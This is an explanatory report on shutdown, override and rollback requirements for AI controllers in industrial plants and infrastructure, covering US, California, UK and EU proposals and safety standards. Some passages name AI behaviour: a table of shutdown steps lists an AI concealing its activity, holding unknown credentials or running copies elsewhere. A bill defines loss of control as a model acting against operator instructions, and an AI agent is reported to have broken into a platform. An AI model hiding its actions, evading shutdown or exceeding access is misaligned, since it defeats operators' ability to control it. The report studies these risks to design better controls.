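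In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's account, Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

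A plant that relied on either model would have lost its controller for 19 days over a security concern unrelated to how the model ran the plant. Because the controls applied to only those two models, the plant might have switched to an older one if it had already validated that model for the job.

### Proposals for an AI kill switch

The June order used export law, which Congress didn't design for emergency shutdowns. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would provide a more specific power. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off users or shut the system down entirely.

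The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of economic damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and loss of control. Loss of control can include a model pursuing an unintended goal by acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. If a hosted controller kept filling the tank after the operator told it to stop, that might qualify even if the tank didn't overflow.

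The order would come much too late to protect that tank, because a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident and the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before acting. An order could still protect other plants that use the same model, but it could also deprive them of a controller that was working well.

The bill would require the department, when writing the rules, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and gradual measures such as slowing a model or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. These measures resemble fallback and rollback in a process plant, but on a larger scale. A duty to consider them is weak, however, and the company would have to warn users of an order only "to the extent practicable". The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay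 in force meanwhile. The bill gives the plant no appeal of its own. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI kill switch bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out a gap in the bill. It exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to others, but the breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

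Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lieu will join the House leadership. But President Trump threatened before the midterm elections to veto Democratic legislation. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) recalls this threat and notes that AI is one of the few areas with support from both parties. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills from September, both still proposals. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents, and Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr introduced an AI Emergency Button Act.

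California has also started work on a shutdown power but does not yet have one. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). A panel of four experts advised on the work and considered a proposal to require an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

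The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified ways to shut down their models and would allow the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). A CalMatters report that Lost Coast Outpost (2026) republished, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, adds that the state would use this power when a company refused to act. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These changes need legislation, and lawmakers can't introduce new bills until they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them on "real shutdown authority".

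The British government rejected a state shutdown power in September 2026, after members of both houses of Parliament proposed one. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. It argued that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't prevent its development or misuse elsewhere. The proposal can continue through Parliament but is unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The EU instead requires providers to build a stop function into high-risk systems for the people who oversee them.

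The British argument is persuasive for a cyberattack launched from abroad. It is less relevant to a faulty model controlling a British water plant, because cutting the plant's connection to the model would end the model's control wherever its servers were. The plant's own staff can do that by unplugging a cable, so this case doesn't require a national switch either.

### What a shutdown order can reach

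In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, explain that such interventions could range from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting a whole data centre, and from blocking one network address to blocking many. Broader actions cause more collateral disruption. Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, how to halt it with the least disruption, who controls that switch, and how to verify that it worked.

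If a hosted model misbehaves at one plant, officials can suspend that plant's account and leave every other customer's controller running. Cutting power to the data centre would stop all of those controllers, along with unrelated programs running there. But before officials can suspend an account, they must identify the one responsible, and they may not have time.

Companies may be slow to shut systems down voluntarily. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND tells Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial and a global one almost impossible. He adds that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because a shutdown would disrupt their operations and hurt their competitive position. This is the best argument for giving someone else the authority to order a shutdown.

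Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, suggests in the same article that each data-centre chip could run only while it receives a regular message from the authorities. This resembles the tank's valve, which closes when its current fails, and would have the same drawback. A fault in the system that sends the messages could stop every chip, and every plant controller running on those chips, within about a minute.

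The most drastic option is to cut a data centre's electricity. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this both quickly and lawfully. They describe six steps of escalation, each with its own way of failing:

| Step | Why it might fail |
|---|---|
| Detect the problem | the AI conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
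| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | it holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the facility | the operator is unwilling or unreachable |
| Compel network companies to disconnect it | officials miss one of many connections |
| Cut the grid supply | backup power keeps the facility running |

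If companies refuse to cooperate, officials would realistically have to go through the courts, which takes time. Backup power is also a serious obstacle to cutting a system's electricity, as the grid disturbances in Northern Virginia showed. Colgan and colleagues expect a power cut to be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

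A plant that uses a hosted model needs a local way for staff to disconnect it, because the authorities may fail to stop a model that is harming the plant. The plant also needs a local fallback, because the authorities may stop a model that is running the plant well, possibly without notice. A watchdog timer on site could detect the missing commands within seconds and switch control of the valves to the fallback, which should be able to run the plant for at least 19 days, the length of time that Anthropic's models were unavailable.

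## What do industrial safety standards require?

The main laws and industry standards for machines, process plants, aircraft and road vehicles require a way to stop an automatic system, take over from it or bring it to a safe state. This requirement applies even if the system has passed its tests. The rules require much less for rollback. Most require a company to be able to recover from a failure, which it can often do without keeping the previous version of its controller.

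### Emergency stops on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how an emergency stop should work. The standard is voluntary, but many designers follow it to show that their machines meet EU law. If a standard for a particular kind of machine differs from it, the more specific standard takes precedence.

The emergency stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protections such as fire suppression. After someone presses the button, no start command may work until a person resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The button on the tank's pump must therefore work the same way whether the learned controller, the old program or an operator is setting the speed.

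ISO also requires a design that lets people press the button without considering the consequences. In the tank example, an emergency stop leaves the upstream unit with nowhere to send its product. The designer must solve that problem in advance, perhaps with a spare tank, so that an operator doesn't have to think about it while the level is rising. This requirement would be much harder to meet for a train in a tunnel.

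The emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure", so a designer may not use it as a substitute for guards, level switches or other safety functions. ISO requires an emergency stop on all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where it would not reduce the risk. A plant with a validated controller still needs an emergency stop because, although the controller makes emergencies rarer, the stop would still reduce the remaining risk.

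### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, makes similar requirements binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 to manufacturers that sell machinery in the EU or build it there for their own use. Machinery generally means linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a motor or other drive, so it includes the tank's pump. The regulation largely excludes cars, aircraft, ships and trains, as well as equipment for nuclear sites if complying could undermine nuclear safety.

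A machine needs an emergency stop unless it is hand-held or hand-guided, or unless such a device "would not lessen the risk". The second exception applies if the device would not shorten the stopping time, or if it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. For example, if a fan's ordinary off switch already cuts the power at once, an emergency stop wouldn't stop the blades any sooner. The fan would still need its off switch, because every machine must have an ordinary stop control that takes priority over the start controls.

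The emergency stop must also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. On the tank, this would include the pump on a second filling line. Losing the network connection must not create a hazard or prevent the machine from stopping. A manufacturer that relies on a hosted model therefore has to plan for the model becoming unavailable.

Manufacturers have extra duties for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term the regulation doesn't define. It clearly covers a controller that keeps learning on site, but it is less clear whether it covers a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times to keep them safe. If software performs a machine's safety functions, the machine must record data on the safety decisions,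 and the manufacturer must ensure the data are kept for a year.

For all machines, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could cause a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a controller that keeps learning would not be allowed to move a safety limit to improve its score.

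Engineers could meet the duty to correct a machine by rolling it back, retraining it or tightening its limits. The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions, which must remain available for five years after each upload. The log would show which version was running in January, but it doesn't have to contain a copy that the plant could restore. The machine must also be able to identify its installed safety software at any time, which helps engineers confirm that a rollback worked.

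Under the regulation, a software change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not planned for it and it adds enough risk to require new protective measures. A monthly update planned from the start would normally not count, even though trial results for the old version are little evidence about the new one.

### Driverless mobile machines

The emergency stop clause doesn't apply to the travel of autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless mining trucks. Instead, these machines must be able to brake safely under all permitted loads, speeds and slopes. They must also work inside a guarded zone or detect nearby people and obstacles, and the risk assessment may require both.

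Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to monitor the machine. The supervisor may command it only to stop, start or move to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are operating. The machine must not run when the supervisory function is off.

The machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders, so that it still has protection if the supervisor is slow or mistaken. The European Union allows remote starting but requires a view of the area. This reduces the danger to anyone working on the machine, provided the cameras have no blind spots.

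### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

A learned controller that performs a safety function in a machine could have fallen under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, removes most of this overlap by moving machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

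The Omnibus leaves the emergency stop clause unchanged, but manufacturers may have to follow the general machinery rules for up to 18 months before the AI-specific ones exist. In the meantime, they can use standards written for the AI Act to show compliance, once those are available. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the aim as reorganizing the duties rather than removing them. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

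The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only improves performance or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A program that makes a pump run more efficiently would not count if its worst failure wasted electricity, but it would count if a failure could overfill a tank of flammable liquid.

### Process plants and IEC 61511

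The main standard for the tank as a whole is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. It is voluntary, but British and American regulators treat it as good practice, so a company that departs from it may have to justify its choice.

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 requires the plant's ordinary control system to be separate and independent enough that it can't compromise the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard. Meeting it with a neural network would be very hard, because the standard calls for engineers to specify, review and test the software in detail.

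The plant also needs a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that can operate the safety system's valves and switches without going through the logic solver, the part that decides when to trip. The control then still works if the logic solver fails. The plant's written safety requirements may direct otherwise, for example when valves must close in an order that a simple button can't ensure.

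A plant may keep running with part of the safety system bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that other measures make up for the lost protection. Someone must authorize and log each bypass. If an operator bridges a level switch with wire because it keeps tripping, the plant has broken all of these rules.

IEC 61511 also limits how reliable a plant can assume its controller is. Unless the control system meets the standard, the plant must assume that the system's dangerous failures will require the protections to act at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), even if it has run longer than that without such a failure.

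This limit weakens the cost argument for removing the tank's automatic trip. Under the illustrative costs used earlier, the trip pays for itself only if the controller would overfill the tank at least once every 25 years. A plant that follows IEC 61511 has to assume this will happen about every 11 years, however well the controller did in its trial. At that rate, the trip would save about $440,000 a year, more than the $200,000 a year its false trips would cost.

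The standard lets a plant omit an automatic trip if the risk assessment shows that it isn't needed, as might be the case for a tank of water. The plant then has to show that it could tolerate an overflow about every 11 years, or that something else prevents overflows.

### AI inside a safety function

A learned program could also be part of the protection. For instance, a camera system might use a neural network to stop a machine when someone comes too close. The older standards call for line-by-line review, which engineers can't do for such a network.

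ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, gives guidance on this problem but contains no requirements. It classifies AI partly by its role. A network that decides when to stop the machine gets the closest attention. The tank's learned controller belongs in a lower class because it is outside the safety function but can still cause it to be needed more often. The lowest class is for AI that engineers have separated from the safety function so that it can't affect it.

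According to the report, existing safety standards are adequate for some AI. For other AI, engineers can supplement the standards with other methods, and for the rest no adequate set of methods is known. The report also discusses protections, including a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits and a way to detect when to switch to a backup. Both resemble the Simplex design.

ISO and IEC have been developing a more demanding series, TS 22440, with one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025, and some parts may have been published since. Technical specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

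### Aircraft autopilots

The US certification rule for airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires a way for pilots to take control quickly, rather than an emergency stop. Manufacturers must put an autopilot disconnect control on both pilots' control wheels (or equivalent) and an automatic throttle disconnect control on the thrust levers. Pilots must be able to reach these controls easily while flying by hand.

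Disconnecting the autopilot in normal conditions must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. Both pilots must then receive a visible and audible warning, so that neither assumes the autopilot is still flying. Manufacturers must also assess what would happen if the disconnect control failed.

An aircraft with an autopilot needs a disconnect control to be certified, even if the manufacturer shows that the autopilot is very reliable. But this rule covers only certain functions. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control function MCAS operated when the autopilot was off, so pressing the autopilot disconnect button would not have stopped it. When a rule lists the functions that need a disconnect, somebody has to check whether a new function should be on the list.

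### Driverless road vehicles

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs an automatic fallback. On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

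The regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object by the end of January 2027. The United States isn't a party to that agreement, so the regulation won't bind Waymo's American fleet. A parallel set of global technical rules covers countries outside the agreement, and UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the United States intended to publish the draft for public comment.

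When an automated vehicle can't safely continue, it must reach a "mitigated risk condition", similar to what engineers have long called a minimal-risk condition. According to proposed guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must do this but not how. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to come to a full stop with its parking brake on.

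The Baidu robotaxis that stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads in Wuhan might therefore have met this requirement. Manufacturers will have to report a vehicle that fails to reach the condition when it needs to. But *ADS* (2026), a proposal from the engineering society SAE, points out that they won't have to report one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define. This seems a significant gap, since regulators need to know about badly chosen stops as well as missed ones.

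The UN approach also makes validation more continuous. According to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reports from vehicles in service. This is sensible for software that keeps changing, because the regulator can still learn of faults that the approval tests missed.

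### Recovering after a failure, and keeping an earlier version

A company with a duty to recover must get its equipment working safely again after something goes wrong. It can often do so by reinstalling the current version of the controller, but if that version is at fault, the company needs an earlier one that is ready to run.

UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, governs software updates for road vehicles. It binds manufacturers seeking approval in countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. Before the update begins, the vehicle must have enough power to do either.

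A manufacturer can therefore comply without keeping the old version on the vehicle, as long as a failed update leaves the vehicle in a safe state. The rule also doesn't cover an update that installs correctly and then behaves badly. Applied to the tank, it would protect against a power cut halfway through installing version 8, but not against version 8 overfilling the tank three weeks after a successful installation.

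IEC 62443 is a series of voluntary security standards for industrial control systems, though customers may require it in contracts. Part 3-3, which covers system requirements, calls for backups that don't disrupt the plant and the ability to return to a known secure state after a failure. A recent backup could meet the recovery requirement even if it contains a faulty update, while a version from before the update might not if it has a known security flaw.

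IEC 62443 also requires that a system be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state, such as a closed inlet, if an attack makes normal operation impossible. Security measures must not lock out the accounts that operators use for essential functions, so an operator who mistypes a password during an emergency should still be able to act.

NERC's critical infrastructure standards are mandatory for companies that run the North American power grid, and regulators can fine those that break them. Under CIP-009-6, companies must have recovery plans for their more important computer systems and test each plan at least every 15 months, although a paper exercise is enough. For control centres, they must also check a sample of their backup information just as often to make sure it is usable and compatible with the current configuration.

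For the highest-impact systems, companies must carry out a full recovery exercise every 36 months. If changes disabled the recovery process once every five years on average (the rate assumed earlier for the tank's fallback) and only a full exercise could reveal this, the process would be broken about a quarter of the time.

A companion standard, CIP-010-4, requires companies to record each system's baseline configuration, including its operating system or firmware, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Companies must authorize changes to the baseline and update the record within 30 days. The record would help engineers reconstruct an earlier version of a controller, but it isn't a stored copy of that version. The standard also doesn't list model weights or gauge calibrations among the items to record, and rolling back a learned controller requires both.

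The clearest requirement to keep an earlier version comes from NIST. The OT security guide by Stouffer and colleagues adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to industrial equipment, with separate baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the catalogue calls for organizations to keep previous configurations for rollback, and each organization decides how many. Federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, but companies can follow the guide voluntarily.

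The guide also advises both the supplier and the user to test updates thoroughly, and notes that an OT system may need to be revalidated afterwards. Rolling back to version 7 is also a change, so the same advice applies.

| Instrument | Stop or takeover duty | Rollback or recovery duty | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | Emergency stop that works at all times and in every mode | None | Hand-held or hand-operated machines, and machines where a stop would not reduce the risk |
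| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Emergency stop and ordinary stop control | Ability to correct self-evolving machines, and a log of safety software versions | Similar to ISO 13850, with separate rules for travelling machines |
| IEC 61511 | Manual shutdown independent of the logic solver, and trips where the risk assessment calls for them | No duty to keep an earlier version of the controller | The plant's safety requirements can replace the manual shutdown |
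| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None, guidance only | None, guidance only | Not binding |
| 14 CFR 25.1329 | Quick disconnect for the autopilot and automatic throttle | None | Other automatic functions, such as MCAS |
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | Automatic fallback to a mitigated risk condition | UN Regulation 156 covers updates | Binds only parties to the 1958 agreement that apply it |
| UN Regulation 156 | Safe state after a failed update, if the vehicle can't restore the old version | Previous version after a failed update, if the vehicle doesn't enter a safe state | Updates that install correctly but behave badly |
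| IEC 62443 | Predetermined outputs if an attack prevents normal operation | Backups and return to a known secure state | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |
| NERC CIP-009-6 and CIP-010-4 | None | Recovery plans, backups and a record of the configuration | Low-impact systems |
| NIST SP 800-82 and its control catalogue | No binding duty for companies | Previous configurations kept for rollback | Low-impact systems, and voluntary for companies |

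## What do AI laws and government guidance require?

AI laws apply specifically to AI, while industrial safety standards mostly apply to a machine or plant whatever kind of program runs it. The EU's AI Act is the main law that calls for a way to stop AI in infrastructure. Its duties for such systems don't start until December 2027, and they don't include keeping an earlier version. Montana's legislature considered a similar stop requirement in 2025 but removed it from the bill. Government agencies in the United States and allied countries recommend having a fallback and a known good state, but operators don't have to follow this advice.

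### Override, reverse and stop

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service. The organization that uses the system is the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

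The provider must enable these people, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware that they may come to rely on it too much. They also need two ways to act:

- Under point (d), they can decide not to use the system, or they can disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Under point (e), they can intervene in its operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

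Suppose the tank's learned controller orders the inlet valve to open. An operator can override that output by closing the valve, but reversing it is harder because someone has to drain the liquid that has already come in. Point (d) makes more sense for a decision to refuse a loan, which a bank can reverse by granting the loan.

Reversing an output is also different from rollback, because it undoes one command but leaves in place the same version of the controller, which can issue that command again. Neither point requires anyone to keep an earlier version.

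Point (e) requires the AI system to halt, but not necessarily the plant it controls. A learned controller on a power grid could therefore comply by handing over to conventional controls while the electricity keeps flowing. If it switched off and left nothing in control, the result would be hard to call a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to install, such as a stop button. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a controller that moves valves by itself needs stronger ones than a program that only gives advice.

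Article 14 doesn't explicitly require the stop to work independently of the AI. A button on the operator's screen that only sends the controller a message might seem to comply, even though a frozen controller couldn't respond to it. A regulator could object that such a button doesn't provide effective oversight, but the process industry's IEC 61511 and the US nuclear regulator's policy are much clearer about independence.

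### Backup plans under Article 15

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must perform consistently throughout its life and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including faults in its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans".

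Both of these are options, so a provider could try to meet the requirement another way, such as by training the controller on more kinds of sensor fault. But if a simple fallback would have prevented an accident at little cost, the provider might struggle to show that the system was as resilient as possible. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

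Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loops. For example, a controller that keeps the tank between 75 and 85 percent full will learn only from levels in that range, and may gradually get worse at handling a level of 94 percent. Restoring the last validated copy would be one remedy, but Article 15 doesn't mention it.

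### Which infrastructure controllers count as high-risk

Articles 14 and 15 apply only to high-risk systems. A controller can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because of its role in infrastructure.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or pressure equipment, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. It also covers AI that is itself such a product. The Digital Omnibus took machinery out of this route by moving its AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two European trade union officials, illustrate their concern with a forklift whose emergency brake never engages because its AI fails to recognize a colleague. Until the new machinery rules apply, manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards, but Ståhl and Romani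 argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three conditions for the infrastructure route. The AI must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or an electricity, gas, water or heating supply. The deployer must also be an organization that its government has designated as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

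Chemical plants aren't on that list, so the hypothetical tank doesn't qualify under the infrastructure route. It could qualify if it held fuel oil for a district heating company designated as a critical entity, but an identical tank and controller at a smaller company without that designation would not.

Deployers don't have to tell their suppliers whether they are critical entities, and can instead ask for a compliant system in their purchasing documents. A supplier that sells the same controller to many utilities may therefore find it easier to include a stop in every copy.

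### Safety components and the consequences of failure

The hardest condition to apply is that the AI must be a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary of the infrastructure chapter, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret this to mean that the AI must directly protect the physical infrastructure against risks that would lead to injury or damage. It can do this by detecting danger, finding urgent maintenance needs, preventing or limiting harm, reducing its effects, or supervising another safety system. AI that only improves efficiency or provides cybersecurity doesn't count.

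The draft gives examples on both sides:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Suggests improvements to traffic flow without triggering any change |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies in data on grid stability or shutdown procedures | Forecasts demand, while separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |

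McCann FitzGerald's summary gives no example of a program that sets a pump or valve in normal operation. The heating company's controller keeps the tank about 80 percent full, so its purpose isn't protection, but it can overfill the tank if it fails.

Another law firm's summary, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), explains that under the draft, AI can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, or property, even if nobody intended it as one. SRD describes this test in connection with products, whereas McCann FitzGerald describes a narrower test for infrastructure.

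The AI Act's definition of a safety component already covered components whose failure would endanger health and safety, and the Digital Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps that test. Its new exclusion for efficiency tools doesn't apply to tools that meet the test, so a supplier can't avoid the rules just by calling a dangerous controller an efficiency tool.

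This definition applies to the whole AI Act, which suggests that the heating company's controller counts. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview also describes safety components in infrastructure by what their failure could do. However, an explanatory passage in the original Act describes them as systems that directly protect infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, which doesn't fit a plant's main controller well. The failure test probably carries more weight because it is part of the binding text and the Omnibus reaffirmed it in 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

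It is also unclear whether the test takes other protections into account. If the controller fails while an independent level switch is working, the tank will rarely overflow. The draft excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines where "existing safety systems remain independently operational", in McCann FitzGerald's words, which suggests that other protections matter. If the same reasoning applies to controllers, a plant that keeps its independent trip might stay outside the high-risk rules, but removing the trip because the controller has performed well could bring the controller under them, including the rule that calls for a stop.

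### General-purpose models and retrained controllers

A plant that relies on a hosted general-purpose model may not know who has to provide the emergency stop. The European Commission's draft treats such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk ones. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the model running a waterworks.

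If the AI company has clearly ruled out turning its model into a high-risk system, but a waterworks makes it a high-risk controller anyway, the waterworks becomes the provider and must design the oversight measures itself. The Omnibus doesn't require the AI company to help in that case. If the company hasn't clearly ruled this out, it must tell the new provider about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give it the technical access it needs for testing and validation.

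A deployer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. A heating company that retrains its supplier's controller could therefore take over the supplier's duties. That seems reasonable, since the supplier's tests would not show how the retrained controller behaves.

### When the EU rules start, and which systems they miss

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI in infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

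Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to a type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the date can keep selling more of the same design. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

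A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 may never need a stop for it under the AI Act, while one that installs a newly designed controller two months later will. It's unclear whether monthly retraining would count as a significant change and end the older controller's exemption. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to change an old design. This could help engineers build a long record for one version, but it is a poor outcome if that version has no adequate stop.

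The guidelines on safety components don't appear to be final as of early December 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended its consultation from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines won't be binding, although national authorities will probably follow them. They cover only whether a system is high-risk. Separate guidelines will explain how to meet the requirements and may help settle what an adequate stop is.

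### A draft standard for human oversight

European standards bodies are drafting more detailed rules for Article 14. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and on "safe state transition", which closely match the wording of Article 14.

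The list also has clauses on the time available to react and on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the committee has recognized that a person can't always step in soon enough. This is true of the narrow vessel, which overflows long before an operator could stop it.

Other clauses cover three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. An operator has time to respond to an alert on the large tank. An automatic trip has to prevent overflow on the narrow vessel, though a later review could show that a new software version causes more trips than the old one. The contents list has no heading for restoring an earlier version.

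Following a standard of this kind is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the matching parts of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for the AI Act had appeared, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines for the full set in April and August 2025.

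### How Montana dropped its shutdown requirement

Montana's law began with a much more direct requirement for infrastructure. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, introduced it in 2025 as part of a bill that mainly protects people's right to own and use computers. The introduced version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) applied whenever AI controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, and it had three parts:

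- The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
- Before a full shutdown, the deployer had to consider the disruption it might cause.
- The deployer had to have a fallback that would let the facility keep operating without the AI, and had to review and test its plan every year.

The second rule would make an operator think about the unit upstream before shutting the tank's inlet. The annual test would reveal a fallback that had stopped working unnoticed.

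The bill did not define "reasonable". Twelve minutes might be reasonable for the large tank but would be useless for the narrow vessel. The bill also called for human control, so it isn't clear whether handing over to an old control program would have been enough.

The version Governor Greg Gianforte signed on 16 April 2025 contains none of these three duties. The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system". In the policy, the deployer must take into account guidance such as NIST's AI framework. A plan the deployer has prepared under federal requirements also meets this requirement.

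The law sets no deadline for the policy, so a plant could run its controller for months before writing one. A power company might also argue that its existing recovery plan under federal grid rules is enough, even if that plan doesn't cover taking control away from AI.

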